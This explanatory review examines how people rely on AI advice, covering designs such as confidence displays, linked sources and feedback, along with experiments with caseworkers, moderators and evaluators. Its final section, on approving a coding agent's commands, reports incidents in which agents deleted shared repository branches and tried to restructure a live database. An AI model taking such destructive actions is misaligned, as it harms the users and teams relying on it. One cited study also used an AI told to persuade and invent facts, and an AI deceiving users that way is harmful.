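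Deciding first has uses besides catching errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve diagnostic skills. Spillner and colleagues propose using it while developing a system, then showing the answer immediately once the system is in use. Alternatively, they propose requiring a first decision only when the system's confidence is low.

### Questions and unfinished explanations

Other forms of cognitive forcing ask the operator to do something with the advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six designs in an experiment where 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw it again with one of the designs. The designs were a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions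 from the AI that prompted reflection, and a chart of how well the participant and the AI had done so far.

Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing any of the six designs, so it can't test the effect of answering first. But those initial answers show that committing to an answer only partly protects people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with (46%), about the same rate at which they corrected their wrong answers when it was right (only 200 of 481, or 42%).

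Showing the AI's confidence was the only design that the paper consistently reports as clearly improving accuracy (p = 0.004). Asking people reflective questions or having them state their own confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, although people engaged more when they stated their confidence. Chen, Luo and Sra think these two designs may have demanded too much effort. With only 18 people per design, small benefits could easily have gone unnoticed. The paper is also inconsistent about the other designs. Its abstract attributes an improvement to written explanations, but its results section attributes that improvement to visual ones. It also describes the performance chart's benefit as significant, although the reported p-value is 0.092. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for choosing one design over another.

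A partial explanation gives some of the reasons and leaves the operator to supply the rest. *Cognitive forcing for better decision-making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025), which Schlicker and colleagues cite, treats partial explanations as a form of cognitive forcing meant to reduce overreliance. For the travel claim, the screen might quote the rule, give the applicant's age and leave a blank beside "Does he receive a qualifying disability benefit?" The caseworker would have to open the file to fill it in.

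The benefit should depend on which part is left blank. A blank beside the applicant's age would take effort to fill but wouldn't help the caseworker find the letter. If the system chose the blank, it might choose badly for the same reason it got the case wrong. It would be safer to leave blank the conditions that earlier audits found the system overlooked most often. Filling in an easy condition would take little effort, but others would require a long search, and an impatient caseworker could still type "no" without looking.

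### Confidence displays

A confidence score takes much less time to read than a paragraph. It is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. Suppose a system reviews 100 claims and gets 80 right. It marks 60 of its outputs "90%", of which 54 are right, and the other 40 "65%", of which 26 are right. Both scores are calibrated. If it had marked the same two groups "99%" and "90%", it would have been overconfident by 9 and 25 points. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is a common measure called the *expected calibration error*:

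0.60 × 9 + 0.40 × 25 = 15.4 points

A score can be perfectly calibrated without helping a caseworker decide which files to check, as would happen if the system marked all 100 outputs "80%". The scores of 90% and 65% help because they separate safer outputs from riskier ones. If she has time to check only 40 files thoroughly, choosing the 40 marked "65%" would cover 14 of the 20 errors, while choosing 40 at random would cover about 8. She still shouldn't reject an output just because its score is 65%, since most such outputs are right.

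Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 hard, five-option logic puzzles. People answered alone, then saw an AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles, it showed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

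Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 points when the AI was more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, and by only 2 points when this pattern was reversed. People who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up for a wrong one if the AI seemed sure. People who started with a wrong answer were more likely to keep it, and usually did, when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. Participants also rated highly confident advice as more useful.

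These results show that people take confidence labels seriously, but a real score could not achieve as much. Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" more strictly than usual, counting any highly confident error as miscalibrated. In the usual sense, a score of 90% is calibrated when 10% of the outputs given that score are wrong, as 6 of 60 are in the example above. The 18-point gap is therefore between nearly ideal labels, which no deployed system is likely to match, and reversed ones. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

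Tests of more ordinary displays have had mixed results. Showing the AI's confidence helped in the meal-planning experiment, but showing probabilities did not help students on law-school questions. In the earlier meal experiment, warning people when the AI was uncertain worked no better than the explanation alone.

Some researchers have argued for overstating confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if people reject too much advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. But overstating confidence also hides the outputs that most need checking, and an operator who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to ignore the scores. An agency that wants to show confidence should first compare the scores with a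 sample of correctly decided cases, separately for each type of claim, because a score that is calibrated on average could still be far too high for medical deductions.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let an operator check a system's answer against something other than the system's own text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers and increased reliance on its right ones. Few designs have improved both. The verifiability account would predict this result if people open the sources. The paper warns that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

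For the travel claim, a link to § 273.9 would not expose the mistake. The links would have to lead to the applicant's income documents, including ones the system did not cite, and opening those would take the caseworker longer than following a single citation.

A language model may give different answers to the same question or contradict itself within one answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* identifies such inconsistencies as cues that an answer is unreliable. In its survey of related work, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong outputs in particular.

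A designer could make contradictions easier to see by running a system several times on the same file and showing how the answers differ. If two of five answers included disability payments, the caseworker would know what to look for. Running the system five times costs more, but she would need to read only the differences. However, all five runs might miss the letter, and their agreement might convince her that there was nothing to find.

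### Showing the parts of an answer

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides evidence of that danger. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. A disagreement between those two was meant to prompt people to look more closely.

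The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the advice was right.

| | Combined assessment only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.36 | 0.51 |

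The first two rows come from the paper, and the rest are calculated with the signal detection formulas. People who saw the separate assessments were no better at telling right advice from wrong, but they had to be more suspicious of advice before they rejected it.

The change came almost entirely from cars on which the two assessments agreed. On these cars, people accepted right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Showing people that the assessments disagreed had almost no effect. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

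Overall accuracy was nonetheless 2.2 points higher with the display, although the difference was not statistically significant. The AI was more accurate than the people using it, so they gained by accepting more of its advice. Across the experiment, people rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases and were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, while the four groups scored between 62% and 67%.

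The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. People would then no longer see the assessments agree and be falsely reassured. This design requires evidence that conflicts predict errors in the system concerned, and people could still learn to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

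Written rules can be split into conditions that a caseworker can check. If the travel denial came as a list of conditions, the line "disabled: no qualifying benefit found" would be false, and the caseworker could check it against the file. A car's photographs and specifications don't let people check the right price in this way. A list of conditions may therefore work better than the car display did, but the car experiment is a reason to test it before assuming that more detail will expose more errors. Caseworkers could also mistake a row of confidently worded lines for several independent confirmations.

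### Learning from feedback

In most of these experiments, people never learned which outputs were wrong, so they had little chance to adjust their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In their third experiment, 420 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then got advice from an AI on five of the questions. The AI gave some students the right answer to the first four and gave others the wrong answer every time. After each question, the researchers told only some students the right answer.

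On the fifth question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence, about 95% on average. Among students who discussed the questions with the AI and received feedback, 67% gave in if its advice on the first four questions had been right, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

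Feedback therefore helped students tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one, but it did not help them recognize when a reliable adviser was wrong. When the AI's earlier advice had been right, feedback raised the share of students who accepted its wrong answer from 38% to 67%. Students had learned that the AI was reliable, which improved their trust calibration overall but led more of them to accept this mistake.

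Feedback can also reduce the rejection of good advice. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, the reliable AI initially persuaded 80% of the students whose answer it correctly disputed, and 95% by the fourth question. The second experiment gave no feedback and found no such change. Feedback did not fully correct students' trust, however. In the first experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students on a fifth question, though they had little confidence in their own answer to that question.

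These figures probably overstate how easily a normal system would mislead people, because Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. Conversation also made the AI more persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of students who discussed the fifth question with the AI gave up their right answer, compared with 17% when the AI stated an answer without reasons.

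Feedback may also make explanations more useful. A person who learns that an output was wrong can reread the explanation and see what she missed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of the studies included groups that received feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the uncertainty was large (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanation.

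None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues present the result as a correlation. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. In the experiment on students and incomes, explanations didn't improve people's accuracy even though they got feedback after every decision. This may be because a mistake on one case taught them little about the next.

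Other experiments may have found so little learning because they gave participants no feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people AI recommendations without explicit feedback and found no sign that they learned over time as a group. Schlicker and colleagues also gave no feedback, and most of their participants missed a decline in accuracy from 90% to zero.

A benefits office would have to create this feedback, since appeals alone provide little of it. An expert could decide a sample of files each week, and the office could show caseworkers the results alongside the system's reasons. This takes expert time. The office should break the results down by type of case, so that caseworkers learn which documents to open as well as how often the system is right.

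### How the designs compare

The tasks in these experiments involved meals, students' records, heart sounds, puzzles, car prices and general questions, and none required people to apply a written rule to a case file. Links to sources should transfer most easily to benefits decisions or content moderation, because the rule and the file are the evidence. Splitting an answer into conditions also suits written rules, but the car-price experiment tested a different kind of split. Confidence scores and feedback could be used with any rule, as long as someone can establish which past decisions were right. Having people decide before they see the machine's answer has been tested on the most varied tasks, and its results are among the least consistent.

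| Design | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs, taken together | Fell from 64% to 48% on one choice; no clear change on the full decision | Probably rose slightly | Moderate: one experiment with 199 people and visible errors |
| Deciding first | Rose in one experiment; perhaps rose in the last block of another | Not reported separately | Moderate that it offers no dependable protection; weak that it does harm |
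| Reflective questions or stating one's own confidence | Not reported for each design | Not reported for each design | Weak: 18 people per design |
| Confidence that matches the result, compared with reversed confidence | Lower | Much lower | Moderate that people follow the labels; weak for realistic scores |
| Linked sources | Fell | Fell | Promising, if the sources are sound and people open them |
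| Visible contradictions | Fell | Unclear | Limited |
| Separate assessments beside the combined one | Rose from 58% to 64% | Fell from 30% to 25% | Good for one task, with 240 people |
| Feedback on earlier answers | Fell from 48% to 21% with an unreliable adviser; rose from 38% to 67% with a reliable one | Fell from 20% to 5% over four questions with a reliable adviser | Good for wrong outputs, with random assignment; weaker for right ones |

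## Experiments with professionals who apply rules

Unlike the students and online participants in most laboratory experiments, caseworkers already know many of the rules. This knowledge could help them catch a system's mistakes, but it could also lead them to overrule the system when it is right.

### Food-assistance questions with a chatbot

The closest test of this is an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, who recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for SNAP and other programs, but they don't decide who is eligible.

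Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers took the topics from federal records of errors in SNAP cases, so the questions were harder than those in an average day's work. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, usually an answer with a short rationale. The text appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing.

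The researchers generated many versions of the chatbot's suggestions in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With the help of experts who audit SNAP cases, they picked the most helpful right suggestion for each of the 89 questions in the pool and, for 35 of them, the most plausible wrong one. They then set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, by choosing which version each caseworker saw. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those two, but the results still apply because the researchers controlled the accuracy themselves.

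Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73%) got 57% right. Scores rose to 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and to 76% with the best ones (96% to 100%). The best chatbots made at most two mistakes in 45 questions, compared with three to nine for the middle group, yet caseworkers who used them scored only 3 points higher.

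Once a chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, caseworkers did worse than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and it was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, so they rejected 35% of its correct answers.

Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but mistaken beliefs about the rules probably contributed too. The control group got only 22% of the hard questions right, about the same as guessing. A caseworker who knew she was guessing would have little reason to reject a suggestion, so many of those who rejected correct ones must have believed their own answers were right. Inattention may explain some of the rest, since about 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main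 analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Excluding them gave similar results.

Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their overall trust was therefore poorly calibrated, even though most of them were using a tool that helped them.

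### Rules that caseworkers already knew

The averages don't show how much harm a wrong suggestion did when caseworkers could have answered without help. The results below are for the 35 questions that had both a right and a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
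| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the chatbot accuracy at which the gains from right suggestions would equal the losses from wrong ones. On hard questions, almost any chatbot would help, because caseworkers got few of them right on their own. On easy questions, a chatbot that was right less than about four times in five would make caseworkers less accurate.

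This suggests that an agency should know a chatbot's accuracy on routine questions as well as difficult ones. Nava's own chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If it did no better on the easy ones, it would barely help with them.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. Only four easy questions had a wrong suggestion, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them. A question could therefore count as easy partly because the few caseworkers who answered it happened to know the rule, which would exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. Similarly, a question could count as hard partly because those caseworkers happened not to know the rule, which would exaggerate the benefit of correct suggestions. The researchers also chose the most plausible errors and the most helpful right answers, so ordinary suggestions might be less harmful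 when wrong and less helpful when right.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, caseworkers rejecting correct suggestions will be a much larger problem than caseworkers accepting wrong ones. A rough calculation supports this. If a chatbot gave 85 correct suggestions and 15 wrong ones, and caseworkers responded as they did on these 35 questions, they would reject about 23 of the correct suggestions and accept at most 12 of the wrong ones. The second figure is an upper limit because it is based on caseworkers' accuracy, and some who answered incorrectly may have rejected the chatbot's suggestion and picked a different wrong answer.

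But a count of mistakes doesn't measure the harm to clients. A client may never apply if her caseworker wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify, while a caseworker who doubts a correct suggestion might look up the rule. The experiment couldn't show whether caseworkers would look it up, because the researchers asked them not to use Google, other chatbots or any other outside help.

Questions whose answers depend on facts about the client, like the one about travel to a clinic, were harder for caseworkers whether or not they saw suggestions. These are also the questions where a fluent general answer can most easily be wrong for a particular person.

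### What changes in daily work

In the experiment, a suggestion appeared automatically with every question, but a caseworker in an office has to remember that the chatbot exists, decide it is worth asking and type a question.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues studied Nava's chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. Amplifi, a nonprofit, had added the chatbot to a web tool that the caseworkers used to find benefits for clients. About 65% of those with access tried it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. The most common form of underreliance in practice may therefore be never asking the chatbot, which an experiment that shows suggestions automatically can't detect. But a caseworker who asks only when stuck avoids most of the harm that wrong suggestions do on easy questions.

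Chatbot use also depended on the workplace. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took part in training, managers kept encouraging them and colleagues helped each other. Sites that processed clients quickly used the chatbot more than sites that worked with the same clients for a long time. Staff at the slower sites may have had fewer new questions. These figures don't measure whether caseworkers gave clients better answers during the pilot.

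A trial with government staff shows why a promising comparison with past work can mislead. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a Stanford-led team built for unemployment-insurance adjudicators in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. It didn't recommend a decision or give reasons for one.

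Eight adjudicators worked on past claims in which the worker had quit, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. They produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and those written without it (p = 0.37). The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3.

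All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the agency's original questionnaires (54% to 31%, with the rest tied). An agency that relied on those two results would probably have bought the tool, but reviewers also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original questionnaires (56% to 26%). The adjudicators may have been better than average, taken more care because researchers were watching, or benefited from having no backlog. Any of these would also leave the tool less room to help.

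All eight adjudicators said they needed to edit the tool's drafts, and on complicated claims the editing took up the time that the drafting had saved. Two adjudicators said the tool often found topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted ones. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools might make decisions more consistent across staff. This is a hypothesis to test, because it rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by opinions they gave after using the tool.

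### Whether written reasons improve decisions

The caseworker experiment can't show what the rationales contributed, because no group saw the chatbot's answers without them. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, compared AI answers with and without rationales. It studied the first round of a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts connected to MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from the wider community, used a standard set of criteria to decide which of 48 proposals on health equity should advance to the next round.

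Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail a proposal, with or without written reasons. According to the 2025 version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the evaluators made 3,002 decisions in all.

The study's conclusions have changed between versions. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, and that adding written reasons brought no further improvement. The latest abstract, which the research network TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, measures decisions against the judgments of independent experts. By that standard, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not. In both versions, written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow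 the AI but did not make their decisions better than recommendations alone did.

The extra compliance was mostly with recommendations to reject. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that evaluators who saw reasons rejected more proposals that the expert panel thought should advance. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, adds that they also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. It puts agreement with the AI at about 75% for evaluators who saw its recommendations, with or without reasons, and at 54% for those who never saw them. If those figures are right, the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed rather than how many.

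If evaluators who saw the reasons rejected more of both the good and the bad proposals, that would suggest the reasons made them stricter but no better at judging. Palod and colleagues reported a similar result for reasoning traces in the laboratory, except that the traces made people more willing to accept answers. Reasons for rejecting a proposal may persuade more easily because one serious flaw is enough, while reasons for passing it have to cover every criterion.

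In benefits work, a denied claim is the equivalent of a rejected proposal. If caseworkers respond the same way, a paragraph of reasons would make wrong denials harder to catch. An office that measured only how often staff agreed with the system could miss this problem.

The comparison with benefit claims is limited because a claim usually has a right answer under the rules. Nobody knows which of the 48 proposals would have succeeded, so a "wrong" decision here means one that differed from the experts' opinion. The earliest version of the study suggests that it matters whether there is a right answer. When the model recommended failing a proposal on criteria that called for personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. On factual criteria, reasons made no significant difference, perhaps because people are harder to persuade about something they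 can check.

### Finding the right law for an illegal post

Content moderators apply written rules with a great deal of judgment, and they need to work quickly because they handle so many posts. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024) tested explanations on working moderators. The moderators often ignored general explanations, which didn't speed up their decisions. Structured explanations, which tied words in a post to parts of the hate-speech policy, reduced decision time by 7.4%. The result suggests that professionals will use an explanation if it helps them find the relevant words, though faster decisions aren't necessarily better.

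Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured accuracy instead, with ordinary users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany through an online panel and analyzed data from 450. Each participant saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of which broke German criminal law, for example by inciting others to commit crimes. Participants had to pick the legal provision that each illegal post violated and write their reasons.

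One group had no AI help. Another saw a single provision highlighted, with a short justification. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a justification | Arguments for and against several provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
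| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is one of the largest benefits of any interface in this field. In the laboratory, two-sided explanations seemed mostly to make people more willing to reject answers, right or wrong. Here they did little harm when the AI was right. The 4.7-point difference in those cases could be due to chance, though the researchers couldn't rule out a real loss of about that size.

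The protection was strongest against near misses, such as citing the provision on incitement instead of the one on hate speech. These errors also misled people most when the AI made a single suggestion. People needed less help with provisions unrelated to the post. Near misses resemble the denial of the travel claim, where the system cites a rule that applies but gets the case wrong.

An agency choosing between these designs would need to know how often its AI is right. If we take the percentages in the table at face value, the two-sided design gives more right answers when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, the single suggestion does better, because the AI's errors are too rare for the gains on those cases to make up for the small loss on the others. The two-sided design could still be worth using if errors did enough harm.

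The two groups also differed in two ways at once, since one saw a highlighted answer and the other saw more arguments but no highlighted answer. Removing the highlight may explain much of the difference in results, because it forced people to choose for themselves. A group that saw arguments for and against with one provision still highlighted would separate the two effects. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, which they could do only after assigning people to groups.

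Two coders rated participants' written reasons and found no reliable difference between the three groups, even though choices had improved. A moderator who received these reports would often get the right law with no stronger argument for applying it. The paper's abstract mentions that single suggestions can make the reasons worse, but its results don't show this. When the AI wrongly suggested too broad a provision, most people with either kind of help also asked for severe action against the post, such as removing it.

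Working moderators might respond differently from ordinary users because they know the policy better and see far more posts. They might spot near misses without help, or be too impatient to read several sets of arguments. Their managers would also notice if each post took an extra half minute.

### Biased advice and risk scores

Some errors, such as discrimination, are hard to see in a single case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. They followed both kinds of advice equally often, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. This is a problem for EU law, which relies partly on human oversight to make such systems safe.

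The professionals were not necessarily careless. Discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, and a recommendation to reject one qualified woman can look like an ordinary judgment call. Even a careful reviewer has little to detect when she sees one file at a time. An agency could find the pattern more reliably by comparing outcomes across groups.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers saw an algorithm's risk score when they decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Fewer children went to the hospital with injuries when workers had the score. Measuring what happened to children avoids the problem of deciding which individual recommendations were right, and the result is unusually direct evidence that a tool helped the people it was meant to protect. But the workers saw only a score, so the trial doesn't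 show whether written reasons would help. It also doesn't show that workers knew when the score was wrong.

### Why professionals rely too much or too little

**Expertise.** General experience protected people less than one might expect. In the caseworker experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. In the first version of the competition study, written reasons affected experts and other evaluators similarly. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux says that experts examined the AI's suggestions more closely but usually agreed with them, so the AI saved them no time.

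Knowing the specific rule should matter more, but the easy SNAP questions show that it isn't always enough. Three-quarters of caseworkers could answer those questions correctly on their own, but fewer than a third did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Perhaps many of them remembered the rule only vaguely, well enough to pick the right option from a list but not to defend it against a plausible argument. The same caseworkers rejected many correct suggestions on hard questions, probably in some cases because they were sure of a wrong answer. Professionals may therefore overrule a system when they feel sure, though whether they are right to do so depends on how much they know.

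This would explain how one office can have both problems. A new caseworker with little confidence accepts a wrong denial, while an experienced colleague rejects a correct one because she remembers last year's rule. Training that only made staff more skeptical would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

**Workload.** None of these experiments randomly varied workload, so they offer only indirect evidence of its effect. Caseworkers in the SNAP experiment took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so reading the suggestions didn't noticeably add time, and the caseworkers spent little time questioning them. The Colorado adjudicators had no backlog during the trial and took enough care to do better work than the agency usually does. They might have edited the drafts less under pressure.

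A heavy workload can also cause underreliance. A caseworker with a client in front of her may not have time to type a question and read the answer. Answers from Nava's chatbot averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, although they were easier to read than the policy manuals. Under pressure, people probably do whatever takes less effort, which is to accept a decision the system has already filled in but to ignore advice they would have to ask for.

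The cost-benefit account predicts that people check more carefully when they have more to lose from mistakes, as they did in the maze experiments. A lending experiment suggests that this prediction doesn't always hold. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could see an explanation of why an AI considered one applicant riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the result. Many chose not to look, and they were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on whether the loan was repaid.

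The bonus rewarded them for repayment, not fairness. If the AI predicted repayment well, an explanation that revealed discrimination could only make them uncomfortable with a profitable decision. Higher stakes may therefore make people check more for one kind of error and avoid evidence of another. An agency that rewards caseworkers for clearing files quickly or avoiding overpayments should expect them to be less interested in wrongly denied claims.

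Rewarding reviewers for catching errors also becomes more expensive as systems improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which arises because modern AI fails rarely but unpredictably. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and always catches any error. If 20% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 10 minutes on average, so a reward worth 10 minutes' pay per error would cover her effort. If 1% are wrong, she finds one every 200 minutes, and the reward has to be 20 times as large. The agency could pay her for each check instead, but then it would need a way to confirm that she had done it, such as planting errors.

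The most practical difference between the tasks is probably whether staff can look up the rule. The competition's evaluators could check a factual criterion against the proposal, and written reasons had no significant extra influence there. The caseworkers in the SNAP experiment had only their memories, so a wrong rationale could look as good as a right one. If they had been able to search the manual, they might have caught more errors and rejected fewer suggestions that matched the rules. Gosciak and colleagues recommend adding word-for-word quotations from the policy and are testing whether this improves accuracy, but they warn that caseworkers may not have the time or motivation to follow up on the quotations.

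To check the travel claim, the caseworker would have to find the letter in the file as well as look up the rule. The SNAP experiment summarized each client in a panel of five facts, such as age and disability status, so caseworkers never had to search documents for a fact the chatbot had missed. That search may be the hardest part of reviewing a real case.

### A trial that would separate answers from reasons

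None of these experiments randomly varied written reasons among professionals applying rules with known right answers. The caseworker experiment tested professionals on questions with known right answers, but gave everyone the same kind of suggestion. The competition study varied the reasons, but its only standard was experts' opinions. The reporting study varied the form of the advice, but its participants were members of the public.

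A suitable trial need not be much larger than the one in Los Angeles. Suppose 120 caseworkers each reviewed 45 short case files, and the system's output was wrong in 9 of them. Half would see only the system's answer, and half would also see its reasons with links to the rule and the file. Each group would judge 540 wrong outputs and 2,160 right ones. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike, so these would provide less information than the same number from different people, but they should be enough to detect a large change in how often caseworkers catch errors.

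The researchers should let caseworkers use the manual and record whether each one opened the document that settled the case. They should also record which option each caseworker chose, so that they can calculate overreliance and underreliance. If reasons with links led caseworkers to accept more right outputs and reject more wrong ones, and the improvement came mainly from people who opened the documents, that would be good evidence that the reasons helped them check. If acceptance rose equally for right and wrong outputs and caseworkers didn't open the documents, persuasion would be the better explanation. A session of an hour or two couldn't show whether caseworkers would still open the documents after six months in which the system had nearly always been right.

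## What records of deployed systems show

Records from systems in daily use can show how people review outputs over months when their own work is at stake, but most organizations publish little about how their staff respond to them. Some of the most informative records concern a coding agent, a UK immigration tool and a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect.

### Approving an agent's commands

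Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Some of the commands can do real damage. Anthropic's incident log records that one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another tried to restructure a live database.

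Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts to approve a command, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. But when the agent presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe. The rate can't show whether users approve by reflex, because dangerous commands are probably much rarer than 3%. An automated check that Anthropic ran on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions blocked only 0.4% of them, and the company counted those blocks as false alarms. Users who reject 3% of commands may therefore be rejecting more than safety requires, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy way to do something.

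Fatigue may not be the only reason users reject plans more often than commands. Users can judge a plan quickly because it is in ordinary language and they know what they wanted. They may also reject a safe plan because it leaves out a step or solves the wrong problem, as a way of asking for a better one. A command is usually one small step in work they have already agreed to, written in a notation they may have to decode. Even users who never tired would probably reject plans more often than commands. The 39% figure does show that people don't accept everything the agent proposes.

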